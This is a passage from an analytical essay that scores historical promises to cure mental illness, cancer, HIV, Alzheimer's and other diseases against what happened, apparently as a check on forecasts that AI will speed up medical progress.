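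In 1986, Herbert Pardes, a former director of the NIMH, wrote that there was "an expectation of great change over the next ten to twenty years" (quoted in Insel, 2009, *Translating Scientific Opportunity Into Public Health Impact*). The reasons for such hopes included the dexamethasone test, brain scans for schizophrenia, and a new generation of drugs.

A year later a task force of the American Psychiatric Association concluded that the test caught only 40% to 50% of people with major depression. It also gave positive results in people with other illnesses. Errors of that size make a test useless in practice. If 20 of every 100 new patients at a clinic have major depression, a test with the 1981 error rates would correctly flag about 13 of them and wrongly flag 3 of the other 80. A test that caught 45% of those with depression and wrongly flagged a quarter of those without it would flag 9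 people correctly and 20 wrongly.

Geneticists seemed to do better. In February 1987 Egeland and colleagues reported in *Nature* that manic depression in an Amish family was linked to a stretch of DNA on chromosome 11. Harrington recounts the claim that about 80% of the affected people carried it. In November 1988 Sherrington and colleagues reported a similar link between schizophrenia and chromosome 5 in seven Icelandic and British families.

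Both teams used *linkage analysis*, which checks whether relatives who share an illness also share a piece of DNA more often than chance would explain. The British schizophrenia team put the odds in favour of its link at about three million to one. But it got that figure only after trying several definitions of who was ill and choosing the broadest, which included relatives with quite different diagnoses. The same issue of *Nature* carried a study that found no such link in a Swedish family. When the British team later examined more families, its link disappeared.

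The researchers had withdrawn the Amish result by November 1989, less than three years after reporting it. Two relatives whom they had counted as healthy fell ill without carrying the suspect DNA, and other branches of the family did not fit the finding either. "I realize now how complicated it is and how naïve we were", the mood-disorder researcher David Dunner said in 2001 (Harrington).

### The Decade of the Brain and a new manual

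In July 1990 President George H. W. Bush proclaimed the 1990s the Decade of the Brain and said that "a new era of discovery is dawning in brain research". He named schizophrenia among the diseases this research could help with, but he set no target. Psychiatrists placed particular hope in brain scanners, expecting to see what was wrong with a patient's brain much as a cardiologist sees a blocked artery.

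Researchers scanned many people's brains and found many differences, but these varied from study to study. Hyman (2023), in *The Biology of Mental Disorders*, writes that scans still have no role in psychiatric practice except to rule out a neurological disease. The decade's best-selling drugs, Prozac and related drugs, were safer and easier to take than the older antidepressants but no more effective. Thomas Insel, who later ran the NIMH, concluded in 2010 that the decade had brought no marked rise in recovery and no detectable fall in suicide or homelessness.

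Biomarkers were also meant to improve diagnosis. Psychiatrists diagnose from the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM), which defines each illness by a list of symptoms. Its third edition, published in 1980, had 265 diagnoses. The lists made it more likely that two doctors would give a patient the same diagnosis, but agreement does not prove that the diagnosis corresponds to a real disease. *A Research Agenda for DSM-V*, published in 2002 by the planners of the fifth edition, described how neuroscience might provide a classification based on causes.

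DSM-5, published in May 2013, still defined most disorders by lists of symptoms. A few sleep disorders were exceptions. When diagnosing narcolepsy, for example, doctors could use the level of a chemical in the spinal fluid. David Kupfer, who had led the revision, said that psychiatrists had been telling patients for several decades that they were waiting for biomarkers, and added, "We're still waiting." Weeks earlier, Insel had said that "Biology never read that book" and that the NIMH would therefore stop organising its research around the manual's categories.

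Researchers test a proposed biomarker by checking whether it agrees with the existing diagnosis. Hyman calls this "a fool's errand." If depression were really five equally common diseases, a perfect marker for one of them would be positive in only 20% of people diagnosed with depression, and most researchers would discard it.

Arthur Caplan, a medical ethicist at New York University, objected that categories don't need a molecular basis to be useful. He argued that weather forecasters do without atomic physics, and that people accept their categories because they work (Bostonia, 2014). That is a good defence of using the DSM in a clinic, but it doesn't help anyone looking for the causes of an illness.

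### Thomas Insel's thirteen years

Insel, who directed the NIMH from 2002 to 2015, judged his field as severely as its critics did. In 2006 he and Edward Scolnick, a former head of research at the drug company Merck, wrote a call for cures titled *Cure therapeutics and strategic prevention*. They complained that psychiatric researchers had settled for "incremental and marketable advances" while their colleagues in cancer and heart disease tried to cure people. Every existing drug for mental illness eased symptoms, and nobody proposed that any of them was a cure. They compared settling for such advances to making better iron lungs for polio patients without looking for a vaccine.

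Insel and Scolnick wanted researchers to aim for "complete and permanent remission", and asked how schizophrenia, mood disorders and autism could become as rare as leprosy "less than 100 years from now". In his forecast, Amodei assumes about the same pace for research without AI. But Insel and Scolnick meant the century as a goal, and they thought the field would miss it if it kept copying old drugs.

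Insel and Scolnick proposed to find the genes behind an illness, work out which processes in the cell those genes disturb, and then search for molecules that correct the fault. Imatinib, a drug that blocks a single faulty enzyme and has transformed the treatment of one kind of leukaemia, had been developed this way. They admitted that such a success was "relatively rare in medicine", but wrote, "We now have the research tools necessary." For depression they offered one genetic lead, a short version of the gene for the serotonin transporter, a protein that removes the messenger serotonin from the gaps between neurons.

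In 2008 Insel turned these ideas into a five-year plan for the institute. Psychiatric Times' *NIMH Plans Accelerating Research to Remedies* quotes its vision of "a world in which mental illnesses are prevented and cured". But Insel said in Psychiatric News' *NIMH Lays Out Five-Year Plan to Defeat Mental Illness* that it was too early to expect a cure for any major mental illness within five years, so the headline overstated his claim. NIMH's *Strategic Plan* (2008) also committed the institute to judging itself by patients' health, including fewer early deaths, as well as by grants and papers.

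By that standard, psychiatry started from a poor position. Insel wrote in 2009 that the share of mentally ill Americans in treatment had risen from 20% to 33% between the early 1990s and the early 2000s, yet disability had not fallen. In a large trial of antipsychotics, 74% of patients stopped taking their assigned drug within 18 months. He found some of the best results outside biology. Cognitive therapy halved repeat suicide attempts in one trial, and a programme that helped people with schizophrenia find and keep jobs raised employment sixfold.

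### The target for suicide

Psychiatric News (2014) reported in February that Insel had helped lead a task force that spent three years drawing up a research agenda on suicide. In *A New Research Agenda for Suicide Prevention*, Insel (2014) said the goal was to reduce suicide by 20% in five years and 40% in ten, "assuming all recommendations are fully implemented". That April, he asked a room of campaigners what the equivalent of the seat belt or air bag would be for suicide prevention.

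The American Foundation for Suicide Prevention (AFSP) adopted a similar target of reducing the annual suicide rate 20% by 2025. With the help of experts, it chose to focus on gun owners, health care systems, emergency departments and prisons, then used computer models to find measures that could save lives there, according to AFSP's *Project 2025*. AFSP was less guarded than Insel, claiming in the full title of *Nation’s Largest Suicide Prevention Organization Releases Three Investment Opportunities* (2016) that the investments "Will Reduce Suicide Rate 20 Percent". Its chief executive, Robert Gebbia, said he was "confident we will reduce suicide rates", according to Action Alliance's *Leading Suicide Prevention Efforts Unite to Address Rising National Suicide Rate*.

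The rates below allow for the ageing of the population. They come from NIMH's *Suicide* and, for 2024, from *Suicide Deaths*, an analysis by the health policy organisation KFF.

| Year | Event | Suicides per 100,000 people | Rate needed to meet the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Insel becomes director | 11.0 | – |
| 2008 | NIMH publishes its plan | 11.6 | – |
| 2014 | Research agenda sets its goal | 13.0 | – |
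| 2015 | Insel leaves | 13.3 | – |
| 2016 | AFSP launches its project | 13.4 | – |
| 2019 | Deadline for a 20% cut | 13.9 | 10.4 |
| 2024 | Deadline for a 40% cut | 13.7 | 7.8 |

The suicide rate rose by about a fifth while Insel was in office. The research agenda's goal was to cut it by 20% within five years, but by then it was 7% higher.

AFSP's deadline for cutting the suicide rate by 20% has now passed too. A 20% cut from the 2016 rate would have meant roughly 38,000 suicides in 2025. *Mortality in the United States* (Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson, 2026) reported 48,789 that year, down from 48,824 in 2024. Later data showed nearly 250 more deaths in 2025 than in 2024, according to KFF's *Early Data Show Uptick in Suicide Deaths in 2025* (2026).

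The suicide rate is a poor measure of brain research, because so much else affects it. Guns accounted for 57% of suicides in 2025, and a research institute can't control who owns one. The task force's example of a promising step was a device that shuts off a car's engine when carbon monoxide builds up. Suicides by car exhaust numbered 735 in 2010, less than 2% of the total, and only carmakers or Congress could have gotten the device into cars. Nobody carried out all the recommendations, so Insel's condition was never met. But a forecast that depends on everyone following the forecaster's advice can hardly ever be proved wrong, and AFSP's headline stated no condition.

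Insel left in 2015 for Verily, Google's health company. In 2017 he said that in office he had helped "cool scientists" to publish "lots of really cool papers" at a cost of about $20 billion. Harrington quotes him as concluding, "I don’t think we moved the needle" on suicide, hospital stays or recovery. He held himself accountable for that.

Insel's figure of $20 billion, which critics often cite as the price of failed neuroscience, covers practically the institute's whole budget. The institute spent about $1.4 billion a year, or some $18 billion in 13 years. Besides neuroscience, that money paid for the large drug trials and for a project on treating schizophrenia early, whose patients had a better quality of life after two years than those in ordinary care. The psychiatrist Allen Frances had warned while Insel was still in office that the institute was "betting the house on the long shot"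 of neuroscience and neglecting people who were ill now. The early-treatment project and the employment programme suggest that he had a point, though neither offers a cure.

Insel then joined Mindstrong, a start-up that hoped to detect mental illness from how people use their phones, as Mad in America's *Thomas Insel Leaves the Google-Spawned Verily for a Start-Up* (2017) noted. The company stopped treating patients in 2023.

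### Why the early findings failed

The serotonin transporter gene became famous in 2003, when a study found that stressful events were more likely to lead to depression in people with the short version of the gene. It was a *candidate gene*, one that researchers pick because it seems a plausible cause. They looked at serotonin genes because antidepressants act on serotonin. Hundreds of papers followed on this gene and others like it.

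In *No Support for Historical Candidate Gene or Candidate Gene-by-Interaction Hypotheses for Major Depression*, Border, Johnson and colleagues (2019) examined the 18 genes that researchers had studied most often in connection with depression, including the only genetic lead that Insel and Scolnick had offered for it. Using samples of between 62,138 and 443,264 people, they tested whether these genes were linked to depression overall, or only in people who had suffered some trauma. They found no clear link in either case. As a group, the 18 genes were no more closely related to depression than genes in general.

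Small studies can't reliably detect weak genetic effects, which helps explain how so many researchers could be wrong. Hyman gives the example of a common variant in a gene called *GRIN2A* that raises the risk of schizophrenia by a factor of 1.07. Suppose that half of all healthy people carry a variant this strong. About 51.7% of patients will then carry it, a difference of 1.7 percentage points. In a study of 200 patients and 200 healthy people, chance alone typically shifts the difference by about 5 points either way, too much for the study to reliably detect the real effect. With 75,000 people in each group, the typical chance error is only a quarter of a point, so a difference of 1.7 points is easy to detect.

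Small studies should therefore have found nothing, but they reported many positive results because researchers tried one comparison after another. At the usual threshold for a "significant" result, a test of a wrong idea has a 1 in 20 chance of a false alarm. Somebody who tests 20 unrelated wrong ideas has a 64% chance of at least one. Hyman describes researchers who swapped one symptom for a related one until a result passed the threshold, and who did not correct for the number of attempts.

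Brain scanning had the same weakness. In *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals*, Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues (2022) combined scans of about 50,000 people to measure how strongly differences between brains correlate with differences in mental ability or psychiatric symptoms. The typical correlation was 0.01, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. The largest that held up in a second sample was 0.16.

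The typical study of this kind had scanned about 25 people. With so few, a correlation could plausibly be off by 0.52 in either direction, more than three times the largest real effect. Two honest teams could easily reach opposite conclusions about the same part of the brain. Journals prefer striking results, so the published ones tended to be the most exaggerated. Marek and colleagues studied differences between people, and small studies can still work when they follow the same person over time or look for a large effect. But psychiatrists who wanted to diagnose patients from scans needed to compare different people, which small studies could not do reliably.

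Better analysis, even by an AI, could not have fixed these studies, because 25 scans contain too little information about an effect that small. An AI would need data from many thousands of people, or a different kind of experiment.

### A brain in a computer

At a TED conference in Oxford in July 2009, the neuroscientist Henry Markram said that it was possible to build a model of the human brain and that "we can do it within 10 years". He presented it as a way to help the two billion people affected by mental disorders, whose drugs doctors still chose largely by trial and error.

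The European Union chose Henry Markram's Human Brain Project in 2013 as one of two flagship projects, each with a planned budget of about €1 billion over ten years. Hundreds of neuroscientists signed a protest letter in July 2014 because they thought that nobody knew enough about the brain to simulate it and that the project was badly run. Markram lost control of it the following year, and his successors concentrated on shared databases and computing tools.

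Nobody has built the simulated human brain that Markram promised for 2019. In 2015 his own group in Lausanne published a simulation of about 31,000 neurons from a rat's brain, whereas a human brain has some 86 billion. The European project ended in September 2023 after spending about €600 million. It left useful tools: a detailed atlas of the human brain, an online research platform, and personal brain models that surgeons are testing as a guide to epilepsy operations.

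### The case that progress has begun

Steven Hyman, who ran the NIMH before Insel, describes the failures as harshly as Harrington does, but he thinks research reached a turning point when geneticists stopped guessing which genes mattered. Cheaper methods that grew out of the Human Genome Project let them search all of a person's DNA instead. In 2009 an international group compared 3,322 people with schizophrenia to 3,587 others and showed that very many genes contribute to the illness, but the sample was far too small to identify particular variants with confidence. The later study that Hyman cites, with 76,755 patients and 243,649 others, found more than 250 places in the DNA linked to schizophrenia and identified 120 genes that are likely to be involved.

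A genetic variant that raises risk by only a few per cent can still help researchers find the right process in the body to target. Hyman gives the example of statins, which lower cholesterol by blocking a particular enzyme. Common variants in the gene for that enzyme have a tiny effect on heart disease, but blocking the enzyme works very well.

One such process in schizophrenia may be the removal of *synapses*, the connections between neurons. The brain normally prunes weak synapses during adolescence, around when the illness tends to begin. One of the risk genes, *C4A*, belongs to a part of the immune system that marks synapses for removal, and people with schizophrenia have more of its product in their brains on average. Geneticists also searched the DNA of 24,248 patients for very rare mutations and found ten genes that greatly raise the risk when damaged. A rare fault in *GRIN2A* raises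 the risk about twentyfold, which makes the fault much easier to study in cells and animals than the common variant. Hyman calls the pruning theory "no more than a hypothesis", but thinks the field as a whole is "not likely a false dawn".

His confidence resembles that of Insel and Scolnick in 2006, and he too has spent years promoting this research. But the new findings hold up when other teams repeat them in larger samples. In 2025 the Psychiatric Genomics Consortium's *Trans-ancestry genome-wide study of depression* covered 688,808 people with depression and found 697 associated variants. Later that year *Mapping the genetic landscape across 14 psychiatric disorders*, by Grotzinger and colleagues, analysed more than a million patients and found that five broad groups of genetic influences account for most of the inherited risk. Schizophrenia and bipolar disorder fell largely into the same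 group, which supports Hyman's complaint that the DSM's boundaries between disorders are in the wrong places.

### New drugs since 2019

The psychiatric drugs approved in recent years have other origins. In March 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved esketamine, a nasal spray for depression that other drugs have failed to relieve. It is a form of ketamine, an anaesthetic from the 1960s, and can work within hours or days. In the main trial behind its approval, patients who took esketamine with a newly started antidepressant improved by 4 points more on a 60-point scale than those who took the antidepressant with a placebo spray. In January 2025 the FDA allowed doctors to prescribe esketamine on its own.

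Biologists can claim more credit for brexanolone, which the FDA also approved in March 2019. It is a copy of a substance that the body makes from the hormone progesterone, and levels of this substance fall sharply after childbirth. Patients with postnatal depression had to receive it by drip for 60 hours. Chemists then designed a related pill, zuranolone, that women take for two weeks, and the FDA approved it in 2023. In one trial, women on the pill improved by 15.6 points on a standard scale in 15 days, compared with 11.6 on placebo. The FDA refused to approve it for depression in general, where the results were weaker.

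The FDA approved xanomeline-trospium for schizophrenia in September 2024. Every earlier antipsychotic in ordinary use acts on dopamine, while xanomeline activates *muscarinic* receptors, which respond to another chemical messenger, acetylcholine. The drug company Eli Lilly had tried xanomeline against Alzheimer's disease in the 1990s and noticed that patients had fewer hallucinations and delusions, but the drug also made many of them sick. Years later another company, Karuna, added trospium, an old bladder drug that blocks the same receptors in the rest of the body but hardly enters the brain. The first new kind of antipsychotic in seventy years therefore began, like chlorpromazine, with an unexpected observation in patients taking a drug for something else.

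*Efficacy and safety of the muscarinic receptor agonist KarXT* (Kaul et al., 2024) describes a trial in which 252 acutely ill patients took KarXT or a placebo for five weeks. Symptom scores fell by 21.2 points on the drug and 11.6 on placebo, on a scale from 30 to 210. The effect size was 0.61, and it was almost the same in a second trial of 256 patients. That is somewhat more than the average of 0.47 for the older drugs, but trials with different patients are hard to compare, and five weeks is short for an illness that can last a lifetime. The drug's main advantage may be that it seems to cause much less weight gain and stiffness. In April 2025 its owner, Bristol Myers Squibb, reported that adding it to another antipsychotic improved symptoms by only 2 points more than placebo, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

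Emraclidine, a rival drug that acts on just one of the muscarinic receptors, had a good early result that larger trials did not repeat. In a first trial of 81 patients, those on the drug improved by 11 to 13 points more than those on placebo, and AbbVie paid $8.7 billion for the company developing it. In November 2024 AbbVie announced that two larger trials had failed. In one, patients on the drug improved by 14.7 or 16.5 points, depending on the dose, against 13.5 on placebo. In the other, the higher dose did worse than placebo. Patients on placebo in the first trial had improved by only about 7 points, an unusually small improvement that accounts for much of the drug's early advantage.

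Other new ideas failed soon afterwards. In January 2025 Boehringer Ingelheim reported that iclepertin had not improved thinking or daily functioning in three large trials in schizophrenia. Trouble with thinking and daily functioning is a bigger obstacle to work for patients than hallucinations are, and no approved drug relieves it. In March 2025 Johnson & Johnson gave up on aticaprant, a depression drug with a new mechanism, because it did not work well enough.

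Psychedelic drugs revived talk of a revolution in psychiatry. In July 2022 the US health department indicated that the FDA was on track to approve psilocybin for depression and MDMA for post-traumatic stress disorder within two years, Harrington reports. The FDA approved neither in that time, and in August 2024 it rejected MDMA and asked for another trial. Psilocybin passed its first Phase 3 trial, the kind meant to prove an effect in many patients. Compass Pathways announced in June 2025 that one dose had reduced depression scores by 3.6 points more than placebo after six weeks. Most people can tell whether they have taken a psychedelic, so hope may account for part of that difference.

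The table scores the promises of this era but leaves out the gene reports of 1987 and 1988 because they were findings, not forecasts. For scoring, Pardes's "great change" means a change in diagnosis or treatment that came from brain research.

| Promise | Who and when | Deadline | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A laboratory test for melancholia | Carroll and colleagues, 1981 | Immediate | The test missed about half of people with major depression and never became routine | Missed |
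| "Great change" from brain research | Pardes, 1986 | 1996 to 2006 | No biomarker and no drug with a clearly new mechanism; disability did not fall | Missed |
| "A new era of discovery" in brain research | President Bush, July 1990 | 1999 | Much new knowledge, but Bush had named no outcome for patients | Too vague to score |
| A diagnostic manual based on causes | Planners of DSM-5, 2002 | 2013 | Lists of symptoms, with biomarkers for a few sleep disorders | Missed |
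| Schizophrenia, mood disorders and autism as rare as leprosy | Insel and Scolnick, 2006 | Before 2106 | All three are still common | Still open |
| No cure for a major mental illness within five years | Insel, July 2008 | 2013 | No cure appeared | Kept |
| A simulated human brain | Markram, July 2009 | 2019 | About 31,000 simulated rat neurons by 2015 | Missed |
| 20% fewer suicides | Insel and the task force, February 2014 | 2019 | The rate rose by 7% | Missed |
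| 40% fewer suicides | Insel and the task force, February 2014 | 2024 | The rate rose by 5% | Missed |
| A suicide rate 20% lower | AFSP, 2016 | 2025 | About as many deaths as in 2024, when the rate was 2% above that of 2016 | Missed |
| Approval of psilocybin and MDMA | US health department, July 2022 | July 2024 | Neither approved by then | Missed |
| "Not likely a false dawn" | Hyman, 2023 | None stated | Gene findings hold up; the new drugs have other origins | Too vague to score |

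## How did other promises to defeat a disease turn out?

Many people besides psychiatrists promised cures. Scientists, campaigners and governments set dates for defeating cancer, AIDS, Alzheimer's disease and smallpox, and a few succeeded. Comparing the successes with the failures suggests which diseases are more likely to be defeated as promised.

### The war on cancer

In December 1969 the Citizens Committee for the Conquest of Cancer, which Mary Lasker had helped to organise, bought space in the *Washington Post* for *Mr. Nixon* (1969), an open letter to President Richard Nixon. The committee wanted to conquer cancer by America's 200th birthday, in July 1976, and make it "almost nonexistent", as smallpox and polio already were. It quoted Sidney Farber, a past president of the American Cancer Society, who thought that a cure was close and that the country lacked only the will, the money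 and the sort of planning that had put a man on the moon. Yet the committee also reported that drugs could cure only 4 of about 200 types of cancer.

Nixon was more careful. When he asked in May 1971 for an extra $100 million and for managers whose only goal would be to cure cancer, he set no deadline. In his *Statement About Proposed Legislation To Establish a National Cancer Program* (1971), he warned that "instant breakthroughs are few" and asked for patience. He signed the National Cancer Act that December. Its most optimistic supporters had promised a cure by 1976, according to The Cancer Letter's *A document in perspective* (2021). The death rate from cancer kept rising until about 1990.

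In 1985 the National Cancer Institute (NCI), the government's cancer research agency, adopted a better-supported goal of halving the cancer death rate it projected for 2000. The Cancer Letter's *NCAB Approves Year 2000 Report* reproduces the calculation, in which the share of adults who smoked would fall from a third to 15%, the share of women aged 40 to 70 having a yearly mammogram would rise from 15% to 80%, and patients' survival would improve by 1.5% a year. The planners relied on steady progress in treatment and full use of what doctors already knew, without assuming any breakthroughs.

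But about 23% of adults still smoked in 2000, and the death rate was only 4% lower than in 1980. The planners had expected the rate to rise without their programme, so the fair comparison is with their projection. Even so, the actual rate would be half the projected rate only if they had projected about 400 deaths per 100,000 people, nearly twice the highest rate in the table below.

A later director, Andrew von Eschenbach, set a bolder goal. On 11 February 2003 he told the institute's advisers that he wanted to eliminate suffering and death from cancer by 2015, as The Cancer Letter reported in *NCI Director Sets A Goal* (2003). In *2015*, an interview with Miller (2003), he explained that doctors would eliminate some cancers and control the others without curing them, so that people could live with them as they do with diabetes.

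Von Eschenbach was confident because he thought that knowledge of cancer was growing exponentially, like a penny that doubles every day and is worth 64 cents after a week but more than $5 million on day 30. Scientists had published about 130,000 papers on cancer by 1971 and almost 1.5 million by 2003. Over roughly the same period, the cancer death rate ended almost where it had started. He also mentioned artificial intelligence, which had apparently detected early ovarian cancer from patterns of proteins in the blood. Statisticians reanalysed the data in 2004 and found that the patterns probably came from differences in how the samples had been handled in the laboratory.

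In April 2005 Senator Arlen Specter asked what it would take to reach the goal five years early, von Eschenbach recalled in *A Message from NCI Director Dr. Andrew C. von Eschenbach*. In 2015 about 596,000 Americans died of cancer.

The death rates below are adjusted for the ageing of the population. They come from *Death rates for malignant neoplasms, by sex, race, Hispanic origin, and age* by the CDC, the US public health agency, and, for 2024, from *Mortality in the United States, 2024* (Xu, Murphy and colleagues, 2026).

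| Year | Event | Cancer deaths per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | Campaign for the National Cancer Act | 198.6 |
| 1980 | – | 207.9 |
| 1990 | Close to the peak | 216.0 |
| 2000 | NCI's deadline for halving the projected rate | 199.6 |
| 2015 | Von Eschenbach's deadline | 158.5 |
| 2024 | Latest final figure | 139.4 |

In 1996 the American Cancer Society set a target between these extremes, challenging the country to halve the 1990 cancer death rate by 2015. The rate fell by 26%, which the American Cancer Society (2016) called "a glass half full". Most of the progress was against a few cancers that doctors could prevent, find early or treat well. Among men, deaths from lung cancer fell by 45% and from colorectal cancer by 47%, but deaths from cancers outside the four most common types fell by only 13%.

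The American Cancer Society (2026) estimates that the decline in the cancer death rate since 1991 has prevented 4.8 million deaths, and *Cancer statistics, 2026* (2026) attributes this largely to less smoking, earlier detection and better treatment. But the rate fell by only about 1.4% a year between 2015 and 2024. At that pace, it will reach half of its 1990 level in about 2042. Amodei thinks powerful AI could achieve a 95% cut within ten years, which would require the rate to fall by about 26% a year.

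### The human genome

The scientists of the Human Genome Project set out in 1990 to read all three billion letters of human DNA and expected to finish by 2005. Collins, McKusick and Jegalian write in *Implications of the Genome Project for Medical Science* that the scientists had little reason for confidence at the start. The scientists finished in April 2003, apart from some stretches that their machines could not read.

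The medical promises did less well. When scientists announced a first draft in June 2000, President Bill Clinton said it would revolutionise the diagnosis, prevention and treatment of most diseases, but gave no date. Francis Collins, who led the American part of the project, made six predictions for 2010:

- genetic tests would predict a dozen conditions
- people could reduce their risk of several of these
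- many family doctors would begin to practise genetic medicine
- genetic testing of embryos would be widely available and fiercely debated
- the United States would ban genetic discrimination
- access to genetic medicine would remain unequal

In *Has the revolution arrived?*, Collins (2010) judged that all six predictions had come true, "with some caveats". That judgment is generous, because he also admitted that the project had not yet directly affected most people's health care, which is hard to reconcile with the prediction about family doctors. Only one of the six predictions was about keeping people well. Reading DNA, one step of the research, had become about 14,000 times cheaper in ten years, but most patients had noticed no difference.

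Government colleagues had identified a reason for this in advance. In a 1999 lecture, Collins imagined a young man in 2010 who learns from genetic tests which diseases threaten him and how to avoid them. The CDC's Office of Genomics and Disease Prevention replied that the scenario was optimistic because there was little investment in the studies it depended on.

Collins and his co-authors were bolder about 2020. They expected doctors to choose many drugs according to a patient's genes, and laboratories to profile every tumour. They also expected "designer drugs" based on genes for diabetes, high blood pressure and mental illness. The cancer forecast came closest. Doctors now match drugs to mutations in many advanced tumours, though not all. The forecast for mental illness failed, because the new psychiatric drugs since 2019 did not come from the search for risk genes. That search has produced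 little for common diseases in general. *Twenty years of genome-wide association studies* cites a 2023 review of 40 discoveries about inherited genes that led to new approved drugs. Of these, 36 concerned rare conditions and only 4 common diseases.

Tests that add up many small genetic risks have also been slow to reach clinics. Nöthen and Schumacher's *Polygenic risk scores* (2026) says the tests' use in medicine "lags conspicuously behind" the research. Collins argued in 2010 that people always overestimate what a technology will do soon and underestimate what it will do later. He may still be right about the genome, but a forecaster could use the same argument to excuse any missed deadline. Ara's *The human genome, 25 years later* (2026) concludes that the genome map has only partly met expectations.

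One of Collins's forecasts has not yet reached its deadline. Progress Educational Trust's *Genetic predictions* records that he expected an average lifespan of 90 years by 2030. Life expectancy in the United States was 79.0 years in 2024, about two years more than in 2000.

### HIV and Alzheimer's disease

In April 1984 the US health secretary, Margaret Heckler, announced that scientists had found the virus that causes AIDS. She hoped to have a vaccine "ready for testing" in about two years. People often misremember this as a promise of a finished vaccine. The first American trial began in 1987, about a year later than she had hoped.

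No HIV vaccine has worked well enough for doctors to use. The best result came in 2009 from a trial in Thailand, where vaccinated people had 31% fewer infections than those given a placebo. Later trials of other vaccines found no clear protection. HIV mutates quickly and hides its genes inside human cells. Almost nobody clears the infection naturally, so researchers had no successful immune response to copy.

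Drugs did far better. From 1996 doctors combined several drugs that attack the virus in different ways, because the virus can mutate to escape one but is unlikely to escape all of them at once. The US death rate from HIV fell by 47% between 1996 and 1997. Among American men it fell from 18.5 per 100,000 in 1990 to 2.7 in 2016, according to the CDC's *Age-adjusted death rates for selected causes of death*. The drugs control the infection without curing it. In 1997 Alan Perelson, David Ho and colleagues calculated that two to three years of fully effective treatment might clear the virus, but it survives in resting cells and comes back when patients stop treatment.

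A newer drug, lenacapavir, now provides much of the protection people wanted from an HIV vaccine. In a trial published in 2024, none of the 2,134 young women who received an injection every six months caught HIV, while 16 of 1,068 women on a daily tablet did. The FDA approved it for prevention in June 2025. Anyone who expected prevention to improve only through a vaccine would have failed to predict this advance.

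The US government set itself a harder task in 2012, when it published a plan to "prevent and effectively treat" Alzheimer's disease by 2025. Two drugs approved since 2023, lecanemab and donanemab, remove amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. In the main trial of lecanemab, 1,795 people with early Alzheimer's took the drug or a placebo for 18 months, and doctors rated their decline on a scale from 0 to 18. The average patient got worse by 1.21 points on lecanemab and 1.66 on placebo. Decline was 27% slower on the drug, but that is a difference of only 0.45 points. In the donanemab trial, the difference was about 0.7 points.

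Specialists disagree about whether families would notice such a difference. Both drugs can cause swelling and bleeding in the brain, and a few patients have died. Neither drug restores lost memory, and no treatment has yet prevented the disease. It is fairer to call the goal missed than partly kept, because half of it was prevention and the benefit from treatment is so small, though someone who counts any slowing as effective treatment could disagree. In 2024 Congress extended the national plan to 2035.

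### Smallpox, hepatitis C and Covid-19

In January 1967 the World Health Organization (WHO) began an intensified campaign to eradicate smallpox within ten years. More than ten million people caught the disease that year. Ali Maow Maalin, a hospital cook in Somalia, was the last person to catch it naturally. He fell ill in October 1977, ten months after the deadline. The campaigners had a cheap vaccine that gave lasting protection after one dose. Smallpox has no animal carriers, and its rash is easy to see, so health workers could find each patient and vaccinate everyone nearby instead of the whole population.

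Hepatitis C, a virus that can destroy the liver, became curable without anyone making a famous promise to cure it. Scientists identified the virus in 1989. For years, doctors could offer only courses of injections that lasted up to a year, had harsh side effects and cured, at best, about half of patients with the most common strain. Chemists then designed drugs that block enzymes the virus needs to multiply. Since about 2014, tablets have cured around 95% of patients in 8 to 12 weeks. This is a cure in the strict sense, because the virus does not return unless the person catches it again.

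A cure has not ended hepatitis C, though. The first of the new drugs cost $84,000 per course in the United States, and by the end of 2022 only about a fifth of infected people worldwide had received this kind of treatment. In 2016 the WHO set a target of cutting deaths from viral hepatitis by 65% by 2030, and that deadline has not yet passed.

Many experts were too pessimistic about Covid-19 vaccines. The fastest earlier vaccine, against mumps, had taken about four years. In March 2020 Anthony Fauci, a leading government scientist, said a Covid-19 vaccine would take a year to a year and a half, and many specialists thought this too hopeful. In late June a team at McGill University asked 28 vaccine experts when the general public would be able to get one. Their typical best guess was September or October 2021, but all American adults could get one by 19 April 2021. Britain had authorised the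 first thoroughly tested vaccine on 2 December 2020. In that vaccine's main trial of about 43,000 people, 8 fell ill with Covid-19 after vaccination and 162 after placebo.

A forecast based on earlier vaccines would therefore have been badly wrong. Money, urgency and a fast-spreading virus, which let trials collect cases quickly, made this case different. So did earlier research. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, points out that these mRNA vaccines built on decades of work, mostly by people who were not studying coronaviruses. Officials still overpromised on supply. In May 2020 the US government aimed for 300 million doses by January 2021, but it had distributed only about 50 million by the end of that month.

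| Promise | Who and when | Deadline | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cure for cancer | Supporters of the National Cancer Act, 1969–71 | July 1976 | The death rate was still rising | Missed |
| Half the projected cancer death rate | NCI, 1985 | 2000 | A rate 4% below that of 1980 | Missed |
| Half the 1990 cancer death rate | American Cancer Society, 1996 | 2015 | A fall of 26% | Partly kept |
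| No suffering or death from cancer | Von Eschenbach, February 2003 | 2015 | About 596,000 deaths that year | Missed |
| The human genome sequence | Human Genome Project, 1990 | 2005 | Finished in 2003, with some gaps | Kept |
| Six changes in genetic medicine | Collins, about 2000 | 2010 | Most had come true, with little effect on most patients | Partly kept |
| Gene-based drugs for mental illness | Collins and colleagues, about 2000 | 2020 | None appeared | Missed |
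| An HIV vaccine ready for testing | Heckler, April 1984 | 1986 | First American trial in 1987 | Kept late |
| Prevention and effective treatment of Alzheimer's | US government, 2012 | 2025 | No prevention; slightly slower decline | Missed |
| Eradication of smallpox | WHO, 1967 | End of 1976 | Last natural case in October 1977 | Kept late |
| 65% fewer deaths from viral hepatitis | WHO, 2016 | 2030 | Cure exists; most patients untreated by 2022 | Still open |
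| A Covid-19 vaccine | Fauci, March 2020 | September 2021 | First authorised in December 2020 | Kept |

The cases in this table are famous ones chosen to include both successes and failures, so the share of successes doesn't show how often such promises come true. The cases can only suggest reasons for success, which other cases may support or contradict.

### What the successes had in common

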